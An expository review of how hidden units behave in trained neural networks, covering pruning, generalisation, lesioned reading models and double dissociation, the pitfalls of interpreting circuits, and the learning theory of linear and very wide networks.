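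Hanson and Pratt trained networks with ten hidden units on XOR and on four-bit parity, in which the output depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. They then removed each hidden unit in turn to see whether the network still worked without it. Both penalties applied during training reduced the number of necessary units, and the exponential one reduced it more. But as many as 75 per cent of the parity runs with penalties failed to learn the task in the time allowed. Pushing a network towards a minimal solution during training seems to bring back the learning difficulty that spare units were meant to avoid.

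Kruschke (1989), in *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks*, pointed out that small hidden layers are also more sensitive to noise and damage, and proposed keeping all the units but making them vary together. Suppose ten hidden units each receive 20 inputs, and every unit's list of incoming weights is a mixture of the same two lists. The layer then responds to only two weighted sums of the inputs. A designer could insert two linear units between the inputs and the ten hidden units without changing what the network computes.

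Kruschke called this a distributed bottleneck. In a local bottleneck, only two units remain. The training method adjusts the weights so that units with similar weighted sums become more alike and units with dissimilar ones become less alike. Kruschke reported no experiments, so the practical benefits remained untested. The idea does show that counting active units can mislead, because all ten units in the example could be active by Chauvin's test even though the layer passes on only two independent quantities from the input.

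### Do smaller networks generalise better?

The usual argument for small networks is that a larger network can fit the same training examples in more ways, many of which give wrong answers on new inputs. Chauvin's speech experiments offer some support. With standard training, networks with five hidden units classified about 93 per cent of the test recordings correctly after 500 training cycles and 74 per cent after 10,000. The accuracy of networks with ten units fell further, from 95 to 62 per cent. Constrained training kept accuracy at about 95 per cent throughout, whatever the original size.

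However, the larger networks were no worse early in training, so the problem came from combining size with prolonged training. Chauvin also found that linear networks overtrained, even with a single hidden unit. There were only 63 training recordings and 27 test recordings, so each test recording counted for almost four percentage points.

Hanson and Pratt found a similar benefit from penalties when they trained networks on two samples of each spoken digit and tested them on 50 new samples. Over eight trials, the exponential penalty reduced the average number of necessary hidden units from 17 to 12 and raised average accuracy on the new samples to 65 per cent. It is unclear whether having fewer units caused the improvement, because the penalty also changed the weights of the remaining units.

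Smieja tested the argument about the number of available solutions more directly, treating two trained networks as having the same solution if the distances between their hidden patterns matched, apart from overall scale. For XOR, this method separated the OR-and-AND family from the one-sided family. On parity tasks, a larger share of training runs produced distinct solutions as the hidden layer grew. Part of this increase may come from the measure itself, because splitting a hidden unit also changes these distances.

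Smieja then trained networks on an artificial diagnosis task with five symptoms and three diseases, leaving out 30 per cent of the possible patterns for testing. Performance on the missing patterns stayed about the same from the smallest workable hidden layer up to 70 units, so the larger number of solutions available to wider networks did not worsen generalisation. The choice of training patterns mattered more than the number of hidden units. Networks with widely varying representations can therefore behave similarly on new inputs, at least when the task has regularities that back-propagation finds easily.

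Lawrence and colleagues found cases in which larger networks did better. When the teacher network had ten hidden units, the student networks with the best average performance on new inputs had 30 or 40, depending on the amount of training data. They also trained networks to recognize ten people's faces from five photographs of each person. The largest network had 14 hidden units and 18,210 weights, about 364 for each training example. It had the lowest error on new photographs, and the smaller networks still did worse when all the networks were trained for twice as long.

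Lawrence and colleagues attributed the larger networks' advantage to their being easier to train. Every student network in the main experiment had enough hidden units to reproduce its teacher perfectly, but none did so in the time allowed. The researchers expected that ten-unit students would have generalised best if training had brought their error to zero. The larger networks' advantage was also smaller when the researchers compared the best runs at each size instead of the averages.

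Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997), in *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, gave an example of how much overfitting, or fitting the noise instead of the underlying pattern, depends on the data. A network with 50 hidden units fitted 21 noisy points on a curve without serious overfitting, while a network with three hidden units overfitted when it had only six points. The number of hidden units alone is thus a poor guide to how well a trained network will handle new inputs.

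### Does trimming reveal a strategy or create one?

Reading a trimmed network as a set of rules helps explain the original network only if both use the same strategy. They plausibly do in the rule-plus-exception task, because deleting the exception unit leaves the rule unit unchanged.

The result was different in another of Mozer and Smolensky's tasks, where a network with one hidden unit had to classify toy trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features. Either of two pairs of features was enough to do this, but six of the seven features were partly correlated with the answer, and the trained network used nearly all of them. When Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs one at a time and retrained after each cut, all 100 runs ended with one of the two suitable pairs. Random trimming would do so only 9.5 per cent of the time, since there are 21 possible pairs. The method therefore reliably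 found a simple rule for the trains, but it was not the rule the original network had used.

The size of a trimmed network can also depend on its original size. Burkitt (1991), in *Optimization of the Architecture of Feed-forward Neural Networks with Hidden Layers*, described a method that fuses hidden units with similar functions. It adds a layer of temporary units, each of which starts by averaging the outputs of all the hidden units. Further training makes each temporary unit rely on just one hidden unit, and favours solutions in which temporary units rely on the same one. The method then deletes any hidden unit that no temporary unit uses, and removes the temporary layer.

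Burkitt applied this to XOR and to a symmetry task, in which the network had to recognise whether four inputs read the same forwards and backwards. Each task needs at least two hidden units. The table shows the percentage of successful runs that ended at each size. These runs all used the same strength of pressure to fuse.

| Task | Units at start | 2 left | 3 left | 4 left | 5 left | 6 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
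| XOR | 5 | 34 | 63 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 8 | 17 | 72 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 12 | 13 | 75 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetry | 5 | 19 | 55 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Symmetry | 8 | 4 | 34 | 48 | 13 | 1 |
| Symmetry | 12 | 1 | 15 | 43 | 32 | 9 |

Most runs ended with more than the minimum number of units, and networks that started wider generally kept more. Burkitt suggested that solutions with extra units are probably more numerous than minimal ones. A trimmed network's size therefore partly depends on its starting size, so it isn't a reliable measure of how many units the task requires. For XOR, networks rarely finished with the four units that the lookup table uses, so training evidently doesn't always produce that solution even when the network has room for it.

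Pruning researchers can now examine this question in more detail by identifying circuits, the sets of internal components that carry out a particular behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the individual weights in vision transformers and retrained the models. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang then looked for a small set of internal activations that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class.

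The pruned weights divided more cleanly into groups, but the circuits were slightly larger. A circuit contained 15 per cent of the activations on average in the original model, and between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more in the main pruned models. Zhang also retrained the original model without pruning it, and its circuits grew by 0.24 points in a separate comparison, so retraining accounts for some of the change. The skeletonization experiments lack this control because they always combined trimming with retraining.

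Zhang's results concern pruning after training, whereas *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) examined language models that had few non-zero weights throughout training. It found small circuits that people could interpret. Like Chauvin's penalties, this restriction applies during training, so it can shape the solution from the start.

Skipping retraining removes one source of change but can break the network. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, without retraining it. They used sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which should continue with "Anna". Earlier research had traced GPT-2's ability to complete such sentences to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words.

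Removing 30 per cent of the model's ordinary hidden units left all 26 heads in place, but accuracy fell from 94.8 to 17.7 per cent. Heads that normally copy the correct name now mostly copied the other one. A component can therefore survive trimming without keeping its role. But because the trimmed model could no longer do the task, the experiment doesn't show a network reaching the same answers by another strategy. It also used only one random seed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of the largest hidden units, but their procedure removed the smallest.

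In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) retrained the model after each round of pruning, but to match the original model's outputs. On the same kind of sentence, this reduced the circuit to 24 attention heads, 17 of which had roles documented in earlier research. A comparable circuit extracted without retraining needed 61 heads, including 36 without documented roles. Senthil Kumar concludes that the smaller circuit is part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

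The overlap in heads is good evidence that some of the original strategy survived. In 10 of 11 comparisons, the condensed circuits also predicted the original models' errors better than circuits of the same size extracted without retraining. Mozer and Smolensky retrained their networks on the correct answers, so the training did not favor keeping the original network's mistakes or method.

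## Damaged reading networks with few and many hidden units

Trimming removes the hidden units a network needs least, and retraining repairs the rest. Researchers in psychology have instead removed units and connections at random or one at a time, to see whether damaged networks fail in the same ways as people with brain damage. The pattern of errors depended heavily on how many hidden units the network had.

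### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists use the effects of brain damage to infer how the healthy mind is organised. Their best-known evidence is the double dissociation, in which one lesion harms task B but spares task A, and another lesion does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because task B might just be harder and so fail first.

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two patients with different reading problems. KT could read every regular word and every invented word, but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. The traditional explanation is that people read with two separate modules, one that applies spelling rules and one that stores known words, and that each patient had lost a different one.

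This inference can fail even in simple cases. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. The same system digests both foods, apart from some small chemical differences, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude from these two people that each food has its own digestive system.

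Artificial networks offer a more direct test, because the researcher knows whether anyone designed them with modules.

### Opposite deficits in a small network

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network with eight inputs, 16 hidden units and eight outputs. Each output had to copy the corresponding input, except that when the first four inputs were all on or all off, the last three outputs had to be the opposite of their inputs. Of the 256 possible patterns, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. They presented each exception twice as often as each rule pattern during training.

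Bullinaria and Chater then damaged the network in several ways. The table gives the strongest dissociations they found.

| Damage | Errors on rule patterns (%) | Errors on exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights scaled by the same factor | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| Weights scaled at random | 37.1 | 100.0 |
| Noise added to the weights | 21.4 | 84.4 |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9 | 50.0 |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0 | 25.0 |
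| One input connection removed | 0.4 | 50.0 |
| A different input connection removed | 41.5 | 0.0 |

The last two rows show a double dissociation in a network with a single hidden layer and no designed modules. The two hidden units show a weaker double dissociation. A variant of cascade-correlation, which adds hidden units during training, produced similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on training a network of fixed size.

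The network had about twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few units and connections still strongly influenced the output. Removing one showed which patterns depended on it. Bullinaria and Chater point out that such a unit need not perform any identifiable function on its own. In the terms used for XOR, the lesions revealed differences in unit roles. A neuropsychologist who saw only the errors could have mistaken these differences for separate modules.

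Some of the dissociations may also be less significant than they look. Bullinaria and Chater applied their statistical test 10,000 times to networks with random weights, which had learned neither the rule nor the exception. About one result should have had a probability below 1 in 10,000, but 85 did. The test treats errors on different patterns as independent, but they can't be if the patterns share hidden units.

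### Why large networks lose the exceptions

The double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Bullinaria recounts that a further study with Chater in 1995 compared four kinds of damage: removing random hidden units, removing random connections, shrinking all the weights and adding noise to them. In networks with enough hidden units, all four mainly harmed the exceptions.

One reason is that each hidden unit matters less in a large network. Bullinaria measured this with C, a hidden unit's contribution to an output unit (its activation times its weight) divided by the total input to that output unit. The total includes the contribution itself and the output unit's threshold. If C is greater than 1, the rest of the input has the opposite sign to the total, so removing the contribution flips the output.

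For example, suppose one hidden unit contributes 3.0 to a total of 2.2, which gives a logistic output of 0.90. C is then 1.36. Removing that unit lowers the total to −0.8 and the output to 0.31. In the earlier example of twenty units that contribute 0.11 each, C is only 0.05.

In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria reports that in minimal networks for a simple task, every pattern depended on at least one contribution with C above 1. The share of such patterns fell as the number of hidden units increased, reaching zero above about 150 units. Bullinaria concluded that a reasonably robust network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

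This result adds to Sanger's claim that responsibility shrinks as the number of hidden units grows. The average contribution necessarily shrinks, but Bullinaria's result concerns the largest contributions, so it shows that no single unit remained decisive. It doesn't establish that responsibility is inversely proportional to the number of units, because C also falls if wider networks produce larger totals. Contributions seemed to be spread less evenly across units in the student networks of Lawrence and colleagues, so the task probably matters too.

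The other reason is that when training stops, the totals for regular words tend to be further from the point at which the output becomes wrong. Regular words reinforce one another because they require similar weight changes, whereas an irregular word requires changes that conflict with those of its neighbours. Bullinaria demonstrated this by giving a partly trained reading network extra practice on one word and measuring the error on "tint". Practice on "dint" reduced the error, practice on "pint" increased it and practice on "comb" had little effect.

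A short calculation shows how the two reasons fit together. Suppose the contributions to an output add up to S, and damage removes each hidden unit with probability f. Ignoring the threshold, the average total after damage is (1 − f)S. If n units contribute equally, the standard deviation around this average is

S · √(f(1 − f)/n)

Suppose each hidden unit contributes equally to a total, S, and damage removes each unit with a probability of one fifth. The standard deviation of the remaining total is 13 per cent of S with ten units but only 1.3 per cent with a thousand, so damage to the wide network shrinks every total by nearly the same proportion. If the output counts as correct only when the total is above 2.2, an exception with a total of 3 fails after losing just over a quarter of it, while a regular item with a total of 8 survives until it has lost almost three quarters. In the narrow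 network, the order of failure also depends on which units are removed. The fluctuations are larger when units make contributions of opposite signs.

The first row of the table fits this explanation. Shrinking every weight by the same factor, which leaves nothing to chance, made the 16-unit network lose almost all the exceptions but none of the rule patterns, much as large networks do. Small and large networks therefore seem to have similar margins, even though individual units matter much more in the small ones. Someone who knows the training data has a reasonable chance of predicting which items will fail first in another network trained on the same task, but predicting which hidden unit will be critical is much harder.

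### Results that seemed to disagree

Marchman's 1993 model of English past tenses, a network with 45 hidden units, appeared to contradict this account because damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Dissociations, Confounding Factors and Modularity*, replies that training had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequent practice increases an item's margin as regularity does, so Bullinaria considers this a frequency effect. Marchman's networks were also close to minimal and had some retraining after the damage, and both factors can change which items are harmed most.

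Bullinaria tested the explanation using a network with 100 hidden units. When some items appeared 20 times as often as others, the network learned frequent irregular items before rare regular ones, and the irregular items then survived damage better until the damage became severe. The reply is convincing about Marchman's result, but it also limits the original claim, because a wide network loses irregular items first only if they aren't much more frequent than the regular ones.

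Even a network with many hidden units can show a strong double dissociation, given the right balance of frequency and regularity. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, presenting the irregular ones about 30 times as often. Light damage mainly harmed the regular items, and heavy damage mainly harmed the irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so suitable amounts of the two kinds of damage produced opposite deficits.

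Bullinaria asks whether such a careful balance is unnatural, but gives a reason why it might occur in language. Irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of use unless they are common, so the irregular words that remain tend to be common ones. The result also depends on the kind of damage. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, observe that researchers have often assumed that different kinds of damage are equivalent, while some theories depend on the differences between them.

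Plaut's 1995 paper presented another challenge, using a network that converted spelling to meaning and meaning to sound. Removing connections between the spelling units and the first hidden layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Damage to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a definite meaning, mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. Plaut described this as double dissociation without modularity. Bullinaria accepts the result but attributes the disagreement to how "module" is defined, because the two locations contribute to the two kinds of words to different degrees.

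That reply works for the average effect of damage at each location, but differences between the locations don't explain why random damage to either one could sometimes produce either deficit. The hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so this may be the same small-network effect that Bullinaria and Chater had found. In *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a network doesn't have to combine different kinds of representation, as Plaut's did with spelling and meaning, to produce double dissociations.

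Chance could also produce a few double dissociations in wide networks. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with one route and one mechanism, and argues that its apparent double dissociations are just the tails of a bell curve of performance. By the calculation above, extra hidden units narrow the curve but don't remove its tails, so researchers who damage enough networks will find some unusual cases. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem because the patients with the clearest dissociations tend to become the best known.

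### A reading model with 270 spare units

Bullinaria wanted a reading model that would withstand damage as well as a brain does, and used 300 hidden units for a task that needed about 30. The model was a version of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters. After training with back-propagation on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including the irregular ones, as well as 98.8 per cent of 166 invented words.

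The spare units made the model robust but harder to analyze. In a principal components analysis of the hidden activities, the first three components accounted for 24 per cent of the variation, compared with 38 per cent in a version with 30 hidden units. Cluster analysis, which groups words by the distances between their hidden patterns, put "pint" with "tint" and "give" with "gibe", even though the network pronounced all four correctly. With 30 hidden units, exceptions still ended up in the wrong clusters. Every hidden unit counts equally in these distances, but its effect on the output depends on its outgoing weights.

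Bullinaria also tried discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of hidden activities that best separates groups of words chosen by the analyst. Here the groups were words with a long "i", as in "pint", and words with a short "i", as in "tint". The weights define a direction in the space of hidden activities. The quality of the separation is the share of the variation along that direction that lies between the groups, so a value of 1 means perfect separation.

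With 160 points, the method separated the two sounds perfectly, but it did equally well when Bullinaria assigned the points to the groups at random. With all 511 relevant points in the training data, the score was 0.98 for the real groups and 0.61 for random ones. Despite this gap, the direction found from the real groups failed on new words that the network could pronounce.

Bullinaria then generated 14,766 real and invented words to define the boundary more accurately. The standard method now left thousands of points where the groups overlapped, so Bullinaria adjusted the method's direction step by step until every point fell on the correct side. The adjusted direction still described the network poorly, because most of the words it placed near the boundary were not borderline for the network. The same procedure could also separate randomly assigned groups.

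In this model, the hidden units connect directly to the outputs, so their outgoing weights give the direction the network uses. Bullinaria could therefore measure how far each analysis's result was from that direction.

| Result | 300 hidden units | 30 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the standard direction and the network's | 113° | 24° |
| Angle between the corrected direction and the network's | 63° | 3° |
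| Corrected method could separate random groups | yes | no |

Reversing a direction doesn't change which groups it separates, so an angle of 113 degrees is no worse than one of 67. Even so, the corrected method almost recovered the network's own direction with 30 hidden units but was far off with 300.

### Why spare units make a wrong description easy to fit

A weighted sum of d hidden activities, plus a cut-off, gives the analyst d + 1 numbers to adjust. If there are no more than d + 1 points and they don't line up in some special way, those numbers can reproduce any grouping of the points. Separating 160 random points perfectly in a network with 300 hidden units therefore means solving 160 equations with 301 unknowns.

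With more points than that, the best direction for a random grouping of n points accounts on average for a share of the variation equal to

d/(n − 1)

With 511 points, this is 0.59 for 300 hidden units, very close to the 0.61 that Bullinaria found, and would be only 0.06 for 30. A related calculation shows that about half of all random groupings can be completely separated when n equals 2(d + 1). Almost all can be separated when n is well below that number, and almost none when n is well above it. The number is 602 for 300 hidden units and 62 for 30. The 511 training points are comfortably below the first and far above the second, which explains why the corrected method could separate random groups only in the larger network.

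It is very unlikely that the corrected method separated all 14,766 points into random groups, though Bullinaria's account could be read that way. By the same arithmetic, a random grouping of that many points should score no more than about 0.02 with 300 hidden units, but Bullinaria reports 0.49. That score would be quite possible with the 511 training points.

Spare hidden units can also mislead the analyst when the groups are real. Suppose hidden unit A determines whether the network pronounces a long or short "i", and unit B happens to match A's activity for every word in the sample but has an outgoing weight of zero. An analyst could separate the two sounds perfectly using B alone. But B's direction would be at right angles to the one the network uses, and deleting B would not change the pronunciation. With 270 spare units, there are many such directions.

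One useful check is to run the method on random groups, because a method that finds structure in them would probably find it anywhere. Another is to test new words, since a coincidental match between A and B may not hold outside the original sample. The most reliable check is to use the outgoing weights, or to change the units and observe the effect on the output.

### Several explanations for one network

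Even explanations that pass such checks may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover understandable algorithms from trained networks. They used Boolean functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match a network's internal activity.

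The one-sided solution to XOR shows how easily the number of circuits can grow with the number of hidden units. Suppose we replace each of its two hidden units with k identical copies that split the original outgoing weight equally. The output threshold is still 0.5, so a circuit works if it contains more than half of the copies of each unit.

| Hidden units | Copies of each original unit | Circuits that work | Working circuits with no unit to spare |
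|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 256 | 100 |

All 256 circuits in the largest network use the same strategy, so a critic could reasonably count them as one explanation. But a wider network can also contain circuits that use different strategies, and this objection doesn't apply to those.

A network with four hidden units can combine the OR-and-AND pair with the one-sided pair, keeping all the original weights and the output threshold of 0.5. Either pair can compute XOR after the other is removed, so an analyst who tests circuits only on the four input patterns has no reason to prefer one strategy over the other.

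Neither pair fully explains how the network responds to new inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the full network and the OR-and-AND pair output 1, but the one-sided pair outputs 0. When the inputs are 1.2 and 0.6, the full network and the one-sided pair output 1, but the OR-and-AND pair outputs 0. A network with only two hidden units can't contain both pairs.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. By that standard, either pair would be adequate for someone who only uses the four XOR patterns, but not for someone who wants to know what happens after damage, because damage that breaks a pair doesn't always break the full network. Removing the AND unit breaks the isolated OR-and-AND pair and also makes the full network answer 1 when both inputs are on. Removing one of the one-sided units breaks the one-sided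 pair but leaves the full network correct on all four patterns.

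## Linear and very wide networks, where theory predicts what training selects

For linear networks, researchers can write down every solution and then work out which one training reaches. By contrast, nobody can list all the weight settings that would let a reading network such as Bullinaria's pronounce its words correctly. Networks with very many hidden units allow a different kind of prediction, because no single unit has much effect and the layer as a whole behaves regularly.

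### The solutions of a small linear network

A linear network has no nonlinear function g, so each hidden unit simply passes on its weighted sum. With one hidden layer and no biases, the network computes

y = W2 W1 x

W1 is the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W2 is the table of weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Multiplying the two gives a single table of weights from inputs to outputs. A linear network can therefore compute only what direct connections could, though many different pairs of W1 and W2 produce the same result.

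Suppose the network has two inputs, each either 1 or −1, and should output 9 times the first input. This target has rank one, meaning it depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. With one hidden unit, the weight from the second input must be zero, and the other two weights must multiply to 9. The only freedom is in how those two weights are scaled, such as 3 and 3 or 9 and 1.

With three hidden units, nine weights have to satisfy just two equations. The table shows one family of solutions, in which k can be any number.

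| Hidden unit | Weight from x_1 | Weight from x_2 | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | k | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2k | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2k | 1 |

The total weight from the first input to the output is 2·2 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 9, and the total from the second is 2k − 4k + 2k = 0. Unless k is zero, all three hidden units respond to the second input, but their effects on the output cancel out, so the hidden layer carries unused activity.

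| k | Distance between hidden patterns when only x_1 changes | Distance when only x_2 changes | Output after removing unit 3 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 8x_1 | 18 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 8x_1 − 2x_2 | 27 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 8x_1 − 4x_2 | 54 |

These networks give the same output for every possible input, so behavioural tests could distinguish them only after damage. Their hidden representations, however, are quite different. With k = 0, two inputs that differ only in x_2 have the same hidden pattern. With k = 2, such inputs are 12 apart, while inputs that need opposite answers are only 6 apart. Anyone who clustered the hidden patterns of the k = 2 network would think that it mainly sorted its inputs by x_2.

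### Why small starting weights lead to a balanced solution

Unused activity doesn't affect the output, so the error signal that reaches the hidden units does nothing to remove it. For example, suppose the weights from x_2 start at their values in the table for k = 2, and all the other weights start at a hundredth of their values in that table. If the four input patterns are equally common, training increases the weights from x_1 and to the output to 2, 2 and 1, while the weights from x_2 never change.

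A conservation law shows what happens from other starting points. If the training steps are very small, the following table of numbers stays constant throughout training:

W1 W1ᵀ − W2ᵀ W2

The symbol ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. For hidden units i and j, the entry is the sum of the products of their incoming weights minus the sum of the products of their outgoing weights. To see why it stays constant, let G be the sum of (t − y)xᵀ over the training examples. Training changes W1 in proportion to W2ᵀG and W2 in proportion to GW1ᵀ. Both W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 therefore change at the same rate,

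W2ᵀ G W1ᵀ + W1 Gᵀ W2

and the difference between them doesn't change at all.

In the family of solutions above, every entry in this difference is proportional to k². If the starting weights are around 0.01, the entries start at around 0.0001 and stay there, so training can't reach a solution with much unused activity. It ends close to a balanced solution, in which the difference is exactly zero. If the starting weights are large, the entries may be large too, and they will still be large in the final network.

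For this task, the law implies that in a balanced solution each unit's weight from x_1 equals its outgoing weight, its weight from x_2 is zero, and the squares of the outgoing weights add up to 9. All such solutions have the distances in the first row of the table, but the outgoing weights could be 2, 2 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0, or 1, −2 and 2. Someone who knows the task and that the starting weights were small can therefore predict the representation, but not the role of each unit.

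Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that this law holds for any two consecutive layers of weights with linear units between them. They also proved a weaker law for rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and give zero otherwise. For each ReLU, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights stays constant. A ReLU that starts with small weights therefore can't finish with large incoming weights and almost no outgoing weight.

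Balance within each unit doesn't by itself prevent unused activity. Suppose two linear units compute x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, and each has an outgoing weight of √2. Each unit is balanced because its squared incoming weights add up to 2, which equals its squared outgoing weight. Yet both units respond to x_2, and those responses cancel at the output. Neither law applies to the logistic units in Sanger's network, and both are exact only for infinitesimally small training steps.

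Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can produce a balanced solution even from large starting weights, because it makes the conserved difference shrink steadily towards zero. The result has little unused activity because the sum of squared weights (last column of the table) is 18 + 9k², which is smallest when k is zero.

### Stronger components first

Most tasks involve more than one component. In a linear network, each component connects a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the training data link the two. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how training acquires these components when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. If the starting weights are small and suitably arranged, the strength u of a component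 in the network follows

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The growth rate depends on u because the error signal for each layer of weights passes through the other layer. A component therefore grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. If it starts at u_0, learning takes a time of about

(τ/s) · ln(s/u_0)

Suppose a task has components of strength 9 and 3, and both start at 0.001. The network learns the stronger one in about 1.0τ and the weaker one in about 2.7τ. When it has almost finished learning the stronger component, the weaker one has reached only 13 per cent of its final strength.

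The number of hidden units limits how many components the network can learn. With strengths of 9, 3 and 1 and two hidden units, it learns the components of strength 9 and 3. Training could also stop at other pairs, but those stopping points are unstable. With three or more hidden units, the network learns all three components. The number of units doesn't appear in the equation for u, so spare units can affect the timing only through the starting value, and only logarithmically. Wide and narrow linear networks that start from small values should therefore learn the same components in the same order, until the narrow one runs out of hidden units.

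Saxe and colleagues compared the theory with networks that learned 1,000 features for each of 32 items arranged in a branching hierarchy. The equation closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights, and a tanh network learned the components on a similar schedule. They cautioned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

### When equal functions imply equal representations

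Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, compared two pairs of linear networks, one with small starting weights and one with large. They measured the similarity of two hidden patterns by multiplying the activities unit by unit and adding the products. In the pair with small starting weights, individual units responded differently in the two networks, but the similarities between hidden patterns were nearly identical. In the pair with large starting weights, both networks learned the same function, but the similarities differed too. An analysis of these similarities in one network would therefore have applied to its partner only in the first pair.

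Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, wrote down every solution of a two-layer linear network for any set of training data. Their formula separates the inputs into directions that matter for the task, directions that vary in the data but don't matter, and directions in which the data never vary. Hidden responses to irrelevant directions can vary widely, like k in the example. To show this, they found weights that made the hidden patterns for a set of items form the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task.

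Braun and colleagues then asked which further requirements would determine the similarities between hidden patterns.

| Requirement, in addition to solving the task | Does it determine the similarities? |
|---|---|
| Lowest error on a second set of data | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | Yes |

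The three-unit example shows why the two kinds of noise have different effects. Noise in the inputs passes through the product W2W1, which is the same for every k, so its effect on the output does not depend on k. Noise in an outgoing weight multiplies the activity of its hidden unit, so the unused activity no longer cancels exactly. If every outgoing weight has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the output is 9(1 + k²)σ², which is 9σ² when k = 0 and 45σ² when k = 2. A network with noisy weights therefore does best without unused activity.

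Even the last two requirements can lead to different similarities unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Two networks could thus compute the same function but have representations that don't match, even though the data fully determine each one.

These results create a problem for a common method of comparing networks, which tests how well a weighted sum of one network's hidden activities can predict another's. The hidden layer of a network with k = 1 has information about both inputs, so its activity can predict the hidden activity of any linear network that receives those inputs, whatever that network computes. The hidden activity of a network with k = 0 can't predict that of the network with k = 1, even though the two compute the same function. In simulations, Braun and colleagues found that prediction scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks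 computed the same function.

To see whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 ReLUs to recognise handwritten digits. Its starting weights were small, so after training its hidden patterns reflected the digit classes. The researchers then altered the weights until the hidden units' activities across 1,024 training images formed a likeness of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. So a nonlinear network's representation can also reflect little of its task.

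A further test changed the weights of eight trained networks in ways that preserved the outputs exactly, such as splitting units or adding units with no outgoing weight. These changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory suggests. Splitting increased this sensitivity less than the other changes did, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The test covers only certain ways of altering a trained network, since nobody has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks of this kind.

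### How far each unit moves in a wide network

For nonlinear networks, theorists can make progress by letting the number of hidden units grow without limit. Consider a network with m hidden units and an output of

y = α · (v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + … + v_m·h_m)

where α is a scaling factor that depends on m. Suppose the hidden activities and outgoing weights all start at a size of about 1, with random signs. Their products largely cancel, so the sum is typically about √m. Choosing α = 1/√m therefore keeps the starting output at about 1 for any width. Choosing α = 1/m makes the starting output shrink towards zero as the network gets wider.

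Training differs from this random start because it pushes all the products in a helpful direction at once. Suppose the output has to rise by 1, and each product v_j·h_j rises by the same amount d. Then α·m·d = 1, so

d = 1/(α·m)

| Hidden units | Change per unit with α = 1/√m | Change per unit with α = 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 |

A factor of 1/√m leads to lazy training, in which the units in a very wide network hardly change, but their tiny changes add up to a substantial change in the output. A factor of 1/m leads to feature learning, in which each unit has to change by about as much as its starting size, however wide the network is, so its response to the inputs can adapt to the task.

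The calculation also affects how to interpret Sanger's contributions. With 10,000 units and a factor of 1/√m, each contribution starts at about ±0.01 and training adds only about 0.0001, so contribution analysis would mostly describe the random starting weights. With a factor of 1/m, the starting contribution and the learned part are both about 0.0001. The learned part is inversely proportional to the number of units in both cases, but it would be easy to see in a single trained network only with a factor of 1/m.

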